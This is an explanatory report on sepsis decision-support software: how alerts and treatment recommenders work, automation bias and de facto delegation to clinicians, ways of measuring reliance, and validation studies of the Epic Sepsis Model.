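# Over-reliance on advisory systems in sepsis care: who makes the decision, and who is accountable

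## What do sepsis decision-support systems do, and what is left to the clinician?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection. The infection may begin in the lungs, bladder, abdomen or a wound, but the response can injure organs elsewhere, causing kidney failure or a drop in blood pressure, for example. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign*, the international treatment guideline for adults, reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, about 1.7 million adults develop sepsis each year and at least one in five of them die in hospital, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *IDSA-Led Position Paper Calls for New Guidelines for Improving Sepsis Outcomes*.

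Many hospitals now use clinical decision support for sepsis, software that gives clinicians warnings or recommendations about individual patients. Most of it produces sepsis alerts, which warn that a patient has or may soon have sepsis but leave the choice of treatment to the clinician. Researchers have also built treatment recommenders, which propose doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Formally, both kinds of system only advise, and a doctor or nurse decides.

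### Why sepsis is hard to recognise, and why hours matter

Sepsis has no gold-standard diagnostic test, and its signs vary enormously from patient to patient, according to Ackermann's 2022 review, *Computerized Clinical Decision Support Systems for the Early Detection of Sepsis*. Fever, a fast pulse and fast breathing also accompany a clot in the lung, a flare of heart failure or pain after surgery. Prescott and colleagues report that blood cultures, which check for bacteria in the blood, come back positive in only 10–20% of sepsis patients. The results also take too long to guide treatment in the first hours. Roughly 10–30% of the patients whom doctors start treating for sepsis turn out to have had no bacterial infection. The guideline panel therefore uses four categories (definite, probable, possible and unlikely sepsis) and leaves clinicians to judge which one fits each patient.

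Even in hindsight, it is hard to establish when sepsis began. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, describe a study at three hospitals in which trained reviewers read the complete charts and agreed on the time of onset in 36% of cases.

Simple screening scores have the same problem. In a comparison across 221,429 ambulance records, NEWS2, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs, performed best. It identified 73% of the patients with sepsis, but only 6.5% of the patients it flagged had the condition (its positive predictive value).

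Waiting for certainty is dangerous too, because organ damage can become irreversible within hours. Prescott and colleagues pooled 44 observational studies and two randomised trials on the timing of antibiotics. Earlier treatment was associated with lower mortality, most clearly in septic shock, the form of sepsis in which the circulation is failing. However, the margins of error included no effect, and neither trial found a benefit, although both enrolled mainly patients without shock. The panel still tells doctors to give antibiotics quickly when shock is possible. For a patient who may have sepsis but is not in shock, it allows up to three hours of investigation first, because unnecessary antibiotics promote resistance and have side effects.

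### The decisions, and how firm the evidence is for each

A clinician has to suspect sepsis, test for it, give antibiotics, give fluid, start a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low, and then reassess and adjust. The table gives the current advice on each step from the Society of Critical Care Medicine's summary, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). A strong recommendation means nearly every such patient should get the treatment, while a conditional one means most should, depending on circumstances. Certainty is a separate grade for the quality of the underlying studies.

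| Decision | Advice | Strength | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | Screen acutely ill, high-risk patients | Strong | Moderate |
| Test | Take blood cultures, ideally before antibiotics | Strong | Low |
| Test | Measure lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen | Conditional | Low |
| Antibiotics, if shock is possible or sepsis is probable | Give at once, ideally within 1 hour | Strong | Very low |
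| Antibiotics, if sepsis is only possible and there is no shock | Investigate; treat within 3 hours if concern persists | Conditional | Very low |
| First fluid, if blood supply to the tissues is poor | At least 30 mL per kg of body weight within 3 hours | Conditional | Low |
| When to start a vasopressor | After the first fluid, if pressure stays low | Conditional | Very low |
| Which vasopressor | Norepinephrine before dopamine | Strong | High |
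| Pressure to aim for | Mean arterial pressure of 65 mm Hg | Strong | Moderate |
| Further fluid | Either a liberal or a restrictive approach | Conditional | Low |

There is firm evidence about which drug to use and what blood pressure to aim for, but much less about how much to give or how soon.

Good doctors differ most over fluid. It refills the circulation, but excess fluid collects in the lungs and tissues, and a patient with a weak heart or failing kidneys may not cope with it. No trial has compared different volumes for the first round of fluid; according to Prescott and colleagues, the 30 mL/kg figure rests on observational studies. Their panel suggests at least that much, while a European guideline panel suggests *up to* that much. Trials of treatment after the first round have not shown that one approach is better. Nguyen and colleagues describe one in intensive care, where restricting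 fluid did not lower mortality, and one in emergency departments, where less fluid and earlier vasopressors produced about the same mortality as more fluid. So one doctor may give another two litres while a colleague starts norepinephrine, and nobody can show that either is wrong.

According to Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the central difficulty of sepsis treatment is that doctors often can't know at the time which choices are better for a given patient. That uncertainty is the main argument for building a treatment recommender, but it also makes the recommender's output very hard to check.

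### The sepsis bundle and SEP-1

Hospitals have tried to make the early steps routine with a sepsis bundle, a fixed list of tests and treatments to be completed within a set number of hours of recognising sepsis. In the United States, the main bundle is SEP-1, a quality measure of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older people. Chanu Rhee, a physician who studies sepsis, explains its parts in Healio's *Changes to SEP-1 sepsis management bundle spark concern among experts* (2023). Within three hours, clinicians must measure lactate, draw blood cultures, give broad-spectrum antibiotics and, for some patients, infuse at least 30 mL/kg of fluid. Within six hours, they must repeat the lactate test if the first result was high. For patients in shock, they must also document a second assessment of the circulation and, if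 low blood pressure persists, start a vasopressor.

Scoring is all-or-none, so one missed item fails the whole case. Nguyen and colleagues cite an average hospital compliance of about 49%.

The fluid rule applies when a patient has low blood pressure at the outset or meets the SEP-1 definition of septic shock. The Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), written for the staff who score charts, defines septic shock as severe sepsis with either a lactate of 4 or more or persistent low blood pressure. This definition is older and looser than the one doctors now use at the bedside. EB Medicine points out that a patient can meet the SEP-1 definition without needing a vasopressor.

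A doctor may order less than 30 mL/kg if the notes include the smaller volume and a reason. The Quality Reporting Center's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2024) gives worked examples. For a 75 kg patient, the standard volume is 2,250 mL. If the doctor orders 1,000 mL and writes that this is because of heart failure, 1,000 mL becomes the target and the hospital can still pass. Almost any reason is acceptable, including "due to pneumonia" for an order of 250 mL. But if the doctor orders 0 mL for a 105 kg patient because of heart failure and concern about overload, the order does not meet the rule and the target stays at 3,150 mL. To give no fluid, the doctor must document clinical evidence that the patient would not respond to it, or document that the patient refused it. The doctor still decides how much fluid to give, but has to justify the decision in writing only when it departs from the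 standard dose.

Hospitals have had to report their SEP-1 results since 2015, and a rule of August 2023 put Medicare revenue at risk for those that miss the benchmarks, as Brooks reported. Yet the guideline panel had downgraded the 30 mL/kg fluid advice from strong to weak in 2021 because the evidence was poor, and the Quality Reporting Center (2022) told hospitals of the change. Prescott and colleagues, who kept the advice weak in 2026, warn that conditional recommendations are less well suited to rigid performance metrics and enforcement. Defenders of SEP-1 can point to a large matched comparison of Medicare patients, in which those who got the full bundle died less often within 30 days. Critics reply that the cases that fail the measure often involve complicated patients who would have done worse under any rule. CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are now developing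 measures of outcomes and of hospitals' sepsis programmes, according to Guideline Central's *Hospital Strategies to Improve Sepsis Outcomes* (2026).

### What the software does

The oldest sepsis alerts follow fixed rules. Clinicians choose a set of conditions, and the software checks each patient's electronic record against them. The conditions usually include the SIRS (systemic inflammatory response syndrome) criteria, which are abnormal temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count. A typical alert fires when a patient meets two of these four criteria and also shows a sign of organ trouble, such as low blood pressure. Ackermann found 124 studies of rule-based systems for adult inpatients, and 101 of them used SIRS, alone or in combination. Anyone who reads such a rule can see why it fired, and also that a bad cold might set it off.

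Machine-learned alerts replace the written rule with a statistical model fitted to past patients' records. The model turns vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a risk score, and the alert fires when the score passes a threshold. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which Epic Systems supplies with its widely used electronic record software. TREWS, from Johns Hopkins University, displays the findings behind each alert and lets the clinician confirm or dismiss it. COMPOSER, from the University of California San Diego, can return "indeterminate" when a patient's data differ too much from the data used to train the model. Hospitals use all three systems in patient care, and their measured accuracy varies widely.

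Other systems recommend treatment. The AI Clinician, published in 2018 by a team led from Imperial College London, proposes one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose for each four-hour period. The team used reinforcement learning to estimate, from thousands of past intensive-care stays, which sequences of doses most often led to survival.

Neither the AI Clinician nor its successors have reached routine care. Sivaraman and colleagues write that hospitals have adopted no treatment recommender for sepsis, and they blame worries about bias and a poor fit with how experts decide. Nguyen and colleagues add that most of the evidence on machine-guided fluid dosing is still retrospective. Rule-based and machine-learned alerts, by contrast, both run on ordinary wards, even though the 2026 guideline panel left AI screening to future research and endorsed no particular system. Over-reliance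 on alerts is therefore a question about current practice, while the evidence for recommenders has to come from experiments.

### From a vital sign to an order

A hypothetical case shows where clinicians are supposed to use their judgement. A 75 kg woman with chronic heart failure is on a medical ward. At ten in the morning, a nurse records a temperature of 38.4°C, a pulse of 112 and 24 breaths a minute. The nurse first has to judge whether the readings are right, and may take them again.

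The software checks the new values and issues an alert if three of the four SIRS signs are abnormal or the risk score has crossed its threshold. This step involves no judgment at the bedside. The hospital made that judgment months earlier, when it chose a threshold and so set the balance between false alarms and missed cases.

The nurse then has to decide how seriously to take the alert, considering whether the patient looks ill or has just walked back from the bathroom, and whether to call the doctor. Some hospitals involve another person at this step. With Sepsis Watch, which Duke University developed, a rapid response nurse reviews the model's output and decides whether to escalate. Other hospitals run a "code sepsis" protocol, in which a positive screen brings a team to the bedside. According to Prescott and colleagues, either a clinician or an automated algorithm may trigger it.

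The doctor arrives and judges whether the patient has an infection, since the other decisions depend on it. Pneumonia would explain both the fast breathing and the fever, while the heart failure would explain only the breathing. The doctor orders lactate, cultures and a chest X-ray. Blood pressure is normal, so this is possible sepsis without shock. In that case the guideline allows time to wait for the results before giving antibiotics, and the doctor must decide whether to wait.

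Then the patient's lactate comes back at 4.3 and her blood pressure falls. The doctor opens the hospital's sepsis order set, a prepared list that includes antibiotics and has 2,250 mL of fluid already filled in. The doctor can sign it with one click, but giving 1,000 mL instead, to protect her heart, requires an edit and a written reason. The nurse who hangs the bag can still question the order. An hour later, someone has to examine the patient again and choose between more fluid and a vasopressor.

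This arrangement, in which a person must review or approve a system's output before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop, and here it involves several people. Their judgements are not independent, because the doctor hears "sepsis alert" before seeing the patient, and the nurse with the fluid bag sees an order that a doctor has signed. Prescott and colleagues, discussing ambulance screening, count this "diagnostic momentum" as a benefit because it speeds up treatment, but it would equally speed up sepsis treatment for a patient who has a different condition.

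### Automation bias, over-reliance and under-reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated suggestion instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Psychologists named it in the 1990s while studying automated aids in aircraft cockpits. It can lead to two kinds of error. A commission error means following wrong advice, as when a sepsis alert fires for a woman whose only problem is heart failure, and the doctor gives her two litres of fluid because of it. An omission error means failing to act because the system gave no prompt. For example, an old man is confused and cold, but a nurse who would once have called a doctor about him does not, because his score is below the alert threshold.

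Over-reliance is accepting advice that should have been rejected, as when an intensive care doctor sets the vasopressor dose that a recommender proposes even though the patient's heart rhythm makes it dangerous. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring advice that should have been accepted, as when a nurse who has already closed nine false alerts that day closes a tenth for a patient who does have sepsis. Reducing one can easily increase the other, because a clinician who learns to distrust alerts will follow wrong advice less often but miss more real cases.

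Sivaraman and colleagues think this vocabulary is too narrow because it treats advice as something a clinician either accepts or rejects. A warning may instead prompt a doctor to look again at a blood result, and the doctor's decision may then match neither the advice nor the original plan.

These terms are also hard to apply to sepsis in practice. To call a decision over-reliance, someone has to show that the advice was wrong and that the clinician could have known it. Giving antibiotics after an alert to a patient who proves to have no infection doesn't meet that test. If she might have been in shock, the guideline called for treatment within the hour, with or without an alert.

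## When is the clinician no longer the real decision-maker?

De facto delegation occurs when the system's output determines how staff treat the patient, although a clinician is formally the decision-maker. It is broader than over-reliance, which is a fault in a single decision. Delegation can exist even when all the advice is right, and a doctor who follows one bad alert has not necessarily delegated decisions in general.

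A clinician can stop being the real decision-maker in two ways. A doctor may habitually sign whatever the software suggests, or a hospital may adopt a rule under which an alert starts blood tests and antibiotics unless someone cancels them. In the second case, the doctor's judgement may be sound, but it comes after the order. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on human involvement in AI systems, calls a person in this position a "human-on-the-loop", someone who can stop or change a decision that the process would otherwise produce alone.

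Courts have met the same problem in lending. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells scores to banks, which formally decide who gets a loan. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the score can itself be the decision. The court relied on a finding that banks draw "strongly" on the score, so that a low one leads to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023). British law now applies the idea more generally. Under Article 22A of the UK's data protection regulation (*Rights of the data subject*), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), says in *Meaningful human involvement* that a manager who clicks to reject a job candidate because of a low automated score is not meaningfully involved.

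### Five conditions for a real decision

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that people oversee a system effectively only if they can change the result, know enough about the situation, control their own actions and intend to do the job properly. They also treat the first three as conditions for moral responsibility, so a clinician with little control over a system's output is harder to blame for it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) adds time and incentives to the list.

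The clinician remains the real decision-maker only if five conditions hold, and a hospital could test each of them. The clinician needs information beyond the system's output, time to weigh that output, the competence to judge it, and the authority to reject it without penalty. The decision must also be one that would change if the facts about the patient changed.

A doctor who has only the information the software has can't really check its output. Usually the doctor has more, such as how the patient looks, or his daughter's report that he has been confused for years. If the doctor never used such information, the notes often show it. The reason given for antibiotics is "sepsis alert", nobody has named a likely source of infection, and the order is time-stamped before the examination.

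Sometimes the information is available but the clinician doesn't use it. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a hospital doctor named Patel describes opening a chart and seeing a sepsis alert before reading the history or examining the patient. Patel then began to ask why the alert had fired instead of what might be wrong. Sterz and colleagues warn that an early output like this makes people notice mainly the facts that fit it.

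Time is easier to measure, because electronic records log when a doctor opens an order set and when the doctor signs it. Speed alone is weak evidence that the doctor made no real decision, even if the gap is only four seconds. An experienced doctor may recognise septic shock at a glance, and Sterz and colleagues accept that a worker who hits a stop button by reflex has made a real decision. Stronger evidence is that hard cases get no more time than easy ones. If doctors sign as fast for a patient with heart failure and a doubtful infection as for one with obvious pneumonia, they are probably not weighing the decision.

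Clinicians can lose competence without anyone noticing. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, warns that pathologists who examine bone marrow may lose the skill to catch software's mistakes as it takes over the routine slides and they see fewer of them. On a ward, the equivalent would be a nurse who no longer spots a deteriorating patient unless the score is high. If staff recognise far fewer cases of sepsis during an outage, they had stopped being a check on the software. Even a fully competent doctor may have no firm basis for calling a recommended fluid dose wrong, because trials have not settled the right volume.

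A clinician is no longer the real decision-maker when refusing the system's recommendation has no effect. Sterz and colleagues use "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, like a stop button that doesn't work. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) similarly requires that a physician who disputes a diagnostic tool's conclusion be able to change it, and that the change take effect. A sepsis protocol would fail this test if a doctor cancelled its orders and the patient's next fast pulse triggered them again.

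Penalties for overriding the system are harder to spot. Having to write a reason for giving less fluid is a minor penalty, and Sterz and colleagues think a duty to explain can make people more attentive. But they also warn that people who expect to file a report after each override may let a bad output stand. Signs of this would be managers who query every refused alert but never an accepted one, or doctors who admit in private that they would have withheld the fluid. Patel reports that colleagues hesitated because they were uncomfortable overriding the system, even when they had no doubts about the patient.

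The last condition, that the decision would change with the patient's facts, comes closest to defining a real decision. Two patients might have the same weight, alert and low blood pressure, but only one has a badly failing heart. Giving both the pre-filled 2,250 mL may be defensible, but if several hundred such pairs get identical volumes, the order set, rather than the clinician, is determining the dose.

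The test only works with a fact that the software does not use. If a rising lactate changes the recommended dose and the clinician copies the new dose, the decision has changed with the patient, but only because the output did. The experimenter has to either hold the output fixed and change something that only the clinician could know, or hold the patient fixed and change the output. If the clinician's choice follows the output every time, the clinician adds nothing to the decision.

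A clinician can be influenced by an alert and still be the real decision-maker. A doctor who re-examines a patient because of an alert and then starts antibiotics, for example, has made the decision. Brodkin, who replies to Patel in the same article, points out that unaided doctors also fix on a first impression and stop looking too early, and that an alert can make them reconsider.

### Levels of autonomy, on paper and in use

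Engineers usually describe the division of work between people and machines in levels. Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) set out five levels for medicine in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, using drug dosing as the example. Several of these researchers had worked on the AI Clinician, a system that recommends sepsis treatment.

| Level | Role of the system | Example in drug dosing | Who makes the final decision |
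|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Standard care | Human |
| 1 | Suggests decisions | Clinicians can see the recommended dose | Human |
| 2 | Makes decisions under permanent human oversight | System changes doses while doctors continually check | Human |
| 3 | Makes decisions with a human as backup | System changes doses and alerts a human when it is very uncertain | AI |
| 4 | Makes decisions with no human backup | System changes doses alone | AI |

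Festor and colleagues place experimental anaesthesia pumps at level 2. The anaesthetist chooses how much drug should reach the brain, the software adjusts the flow, and the anaesthetist can take over at any time. Their example of level 3 is a ventilator that gradually reduces its own support as the patient recovers. They consider level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing and doubt it would ever be desirable.

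A sepsis alert or treatment recommender that only displays its output is nominally at level 1, but its level can rise in use without any change to the software. Festor and colleagues' level 2 includes systems whose recommendations a human administers, provided that an expert keeps reviewing them, so a system can be at level 2 without controlling the pump directly. If an intensive care nurse sets the vasopressor to whatever dose the recommender displays while the doctor watches, the system is at level 2 in practice. If the doctor gets busy and stops watching, it is close to level 3.

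This drift matters for safety because each level needs different safeguards. At level 1, Festor and colleagues require little of the software, since a malfunction should hardly affect the decision and the team should be able to work without it. At level 3, they require it to detect when its output may be inappropriate and to call for help. A level 1 product that staff use as if it were level 3 may lack these safeguards.

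Festor and colleagues also stress that a system's level depends on its task and setting. The same recommender could be at level 1 when used by a specialist with two patients, and at level 2 or 3 at night, when one junior doctor is covering forty.

Newer scales divide the range differently. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) has three levels, and at the lowest a clinician must confirm every decision. *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (2026) has six, running from no AI at all to AI as an independent agent. These scales are useful for describing what designers intend, but they can't establish who decides on a given ward, because a clinician can confirm a recommendation without thinking about it. Finding out who decides requires looking at how clinicians behave.

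### How to measure reliance

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the system's output. Hospitals can calculate it from their own records, but a high rate does not by itself show that clinicians rely on the system. If a patient has pneumonia, low blood pressure and a lactate of 6, the doctor will reach the same conclusion as the alert even without seeing it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance only over cases in which the person and the system start with different answers.

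The switch fraction is the share of those cases in which the person switches to the system's answer. For doses, which are continuous, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a counterpart called weight of advice, which measures how far people move towards the advice. If a doctor plans 1,000 mL, sees a recommendation of 2,000 mL and orders 1,500 mL, the doctor has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5.

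Neither number reveals whether moving was wise. For that, researchers have to split the cases by whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures, which amount to this:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person started out wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person started out right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

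Measuring how often people override wrong advice, separately from their overall reliance score, can change how a result is interpreted. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice improved the overall score for appropriate reliance, but participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%).

These measures require a known right answer, which sepsis often lacks, and a record of what the person thought before seeing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance. In 20 of the studies, participants answered before seeing the advice, and 20 used novices or crowd workers instead of people who knew the field. On a ward, the banner is often there before the doctor has formed a view, so there is no first answer to compare. Hospitals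 can then measure only the agreement rate, unless they run an experiment or ask doctors to record their opinion before the software displays its output.

### A worked example with 100 cases

Suppose an advisory system and an unaided clinician each judge whether 100 patients have sepsis, and the true answers are known. The system is right in 80 cases and the clinician in 70. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the clinician is equally likely to be wrong whether the system is right or wrong. Then both are right in 56 cases (80% of 70), only the system in 24, only the clinician in 14, and neither in 6.

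With only two possible answers, the clinician and the system agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. This happens in 62 of the 100 cases, so a clinician who never looks at the screen still has an agreement rate of 62%. Raees and Papangelis describe an older scoring method that uses only the advice and the final answer. It would count 70 of this clinician's cases as appropriate reliance, 24 as under-reliance and 6 as over-reliance, even though the clinician never saw the advice.

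The number of correct decisions therefore depends on how the clinician handles the 38 disagreements. If the clinician switches to the system's answer in half of them, without being able to tell when the system is right, the expected number of correct decisions is 56 + 12 + 7 = 75. The table compares this with other ways of using the same advice.

| What the clinician does | Correct decisions | Agreement rate | System errors caught (of 20) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
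|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the system | 70 | 62% | 14 | 0% | 100% |
| Switches in half of disagreements | 75 | 81% | 7 | 50% | 50% |
| Always defers | 80 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Switches only when the system is right | 94 | 86% | 14 | 100% | 100% |

A clinician who always defers to the system gets five more cases right than one who switches to its advice in half of their disagreements. Switching half the time catches 7 of the system's errors but rejects 12 pieces of good advice. Full deference rejects no good advice but lets all 20 errors through, including 14 that the clinician would have got right alone. On accuracy alone, a hospital would do better to have this clinician approve every recommendation without forming an independent judgment.

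In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for people who can't tell right advice from wrong. If the system does better than chance, their expected accuracy rises linearly with the share of advice they accept, but never exceeds the system's own. The clinician in the example has a slight advantage over them, because an independent opinion carries some information, but is subject to the same limit. When the clinician and the system disagree, the system is right in 24 out of 38 cases, so without further information it is always better to follow the system.

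To do better than the system, clinicians have to correct more of its errors than the number of good recommendations they reject. A clinician who accepts 18 of the 24 good recommendations and overrules the system in 7 of the 14 disagreements where it is wrong gets 81 cases right, one more than by always deferring. That requires the ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones, and the result is still far below the 94 cases the clinician would get right by resolving every disagreement correctly.

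The example also shows that an auditor who sees only the agreement rate cannot tell the best possible clinician from one who does worse with the software than without it. Perfect discrimination produces 86% agreement, but a clinician could also reach 86% by rejecting 14 correct recommendations and accepting all 20 wrong ones, and would then be right in only 66 cases.

Guo and colleagues' method separates two reasons for falling short. The best possible clinician switches in 63% of disagreements, so one who switches in 50% relies on the system too little overall. This lowers the total by 5 cases even if every switch is well chosen, and choosing the cases blindly lowers it by another 14, which explains the drop from 94 to 75. Telling clinicians how accurate the system is might correct how often they switch, but it wouldn't help them recognise the patients for whom the system is wrong.

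The numbers are invented, and assuming independent errors is optimistic, because doctors and software may well struggle with the same patients, such as an old man with no fever. If both were wrong in 15 cases instead of 6, with the same overall accuracy, the clinician would be right and the system wrong in only 5 cases, and perfect discrimination would yield 85 correct decisions instead of 94. The count also weights all errors equally, but missing septic shock is usually far worse than giving a day of unnecessary antibiotics. If the system's 20 errors included most of the shock cases, deferring to it could lead to the most deaths even while producing the most correct decisions.

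Full deference has another drawback, which the score of 80 doesn't reflect. When clinicians override advice, they leave a record of disagreements that someone can investigate. If the software regularly misjudged patients on dialysis, for example, repeated overrides might reveal it. If everyone defers, the hospital has to find the problem some other way, probably by reviewing the cases of patients who came to harm.

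## How accurate is the advice, and can a clinician check it at the bedside?

The invented system in the worked example was right in 80 cases out of 100. When University of Michigan researchers tested the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2021, it had the same accuracy, but it was a poor alert. Because most hospital patients do not have sepsis, software that never issued a warning would have been right in 93 cases out of 100.

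### Epic's first model

Epic Systems released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it by the time of the Michigan study. It gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and their colleagues reviewed 38,455 stays at their hospital in 2018 and 2019, counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, and checked which patients had developed sepsis. They ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

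The website Patient Safety Solutions gives the main results. The model flagged 33% of the patients who had sepsis (its sensitivity) and raised no alert for 83% of those who did not (its specificity). Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Since sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, the counts for every 1,000 admissions are roughly these:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 22 | 44 | 66 |
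| No sepsis | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

An alert therefore raised a patient's chance of having sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of one lowered it to 5.4%. Neither should change a nurse's mind much. Most of the 22 flagged patients with sepsis received antibiotics in good time, so the alert was most likely to help the other 5 or so, about one patient for every 38 alerts.

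These figures depend on where the hospital sets its threshold. Researchers compare models regardless of threshold using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

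Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Part of the disagreement was that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong given its definitions, but considered billing codes too imprecise. He also pointed out that a model built this way predicts the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it.

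### Alerts that follow the doctor's own suspicion

If Singh was right, the model should do much worse on patients in whom nobody yet suspects sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They measured the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time.

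| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order for antibiotics, fluids, lactate or cultures | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model is no better than chance in the last row. That row matters most because in 85% of sepsis cases a doctor had placed at least one of those orders before the patient met the criteria.

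The likely explanation is that the model drew on clinicians' behaviour. Its inputs included antibiotics, and a blood culture order is a sign that a doctor suspects infection. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the research, says she suspects that some of the data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

Some of the drop occurs simply because less information is available early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history, but not doctors' orders. When they left out the later scores, its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Epic's fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if doctors' orders had supplied part of its accuracy.

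Suppose a doctor thinks a feverish patient has a 30% chance of sepsis and orders a blood culture, and an alert fires ten minutes later. If the alert were independent evidence, with the sensitivity and specificity from 2021, it would justify raising her estimate to about 45%. But if the culture order triggered the alert, it gives her no reason to change her estimate, because it only reflects the suspicion she already had.

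### Epic's second version

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees instead of the original formula, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2025 Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. The study covered 227,091 visits at four American health systems, each of which had retrained the model. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. The original version, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

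The new version also depends much less on what doctors have already done. When Wong and colleagues counted only the scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site. This test is weakened because clinicians were seeing the alerts, which may have prompted some of the orders the researchers then used to identify sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided that problem by running a retrained copy of the model silently for 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. They too found no general collapse in accuracy before treatment, but under Sepsis-3, the definition most researchers use, the AUROC was 0.75 instead of 0.89 before the first lactate order.

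False alarms remain the main problem. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals without local retraining, and false alarms were common there too. The table converts the published rates into approximate counts per 1,000 visits or admissions.

| Where | Version | With sepsis | Flagged | Missed | False alarms |
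|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2021 study | 1 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Michigan (Wong and colleagues) | 2 | 41 | 25 | 16 | 163 |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland (Wong and colleagues) | 2 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 43 |
| Mass General Brigham (Dutta and colleagues) | 2 | 29 | 24 | 5 | 188 |
| Tufts (Tuttle and colleagues) | 2 | 33 | 20 | 13 | 120 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used different thresholds and definitions of sepsis. Still, the second version caught a larger share of cases, and at every site at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

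The Michigan row for the second version also excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within that hour and had no usable score beforehand. That is about 18 more patients per 1,000 visits, and counting them as missed lowers the share of sepsis cases the model flagged from 60% to roughly 42%.

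The AUROC of 0.89 makes the model look better than it will on a ward. More than two-thirds of the Mass General Brigham visits were by emergency patients who went home, and it is easy to give a low score to a patient with, for example, a sprained ankle. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

The usual way of scoring also overstates accuracy, because it considers only one score per patient. For a patient with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so a false alarm two days earlier did not count, although a nurse would have had to deal with it. When they instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. When they also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common remedy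 for alert fatigue, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later true ones.

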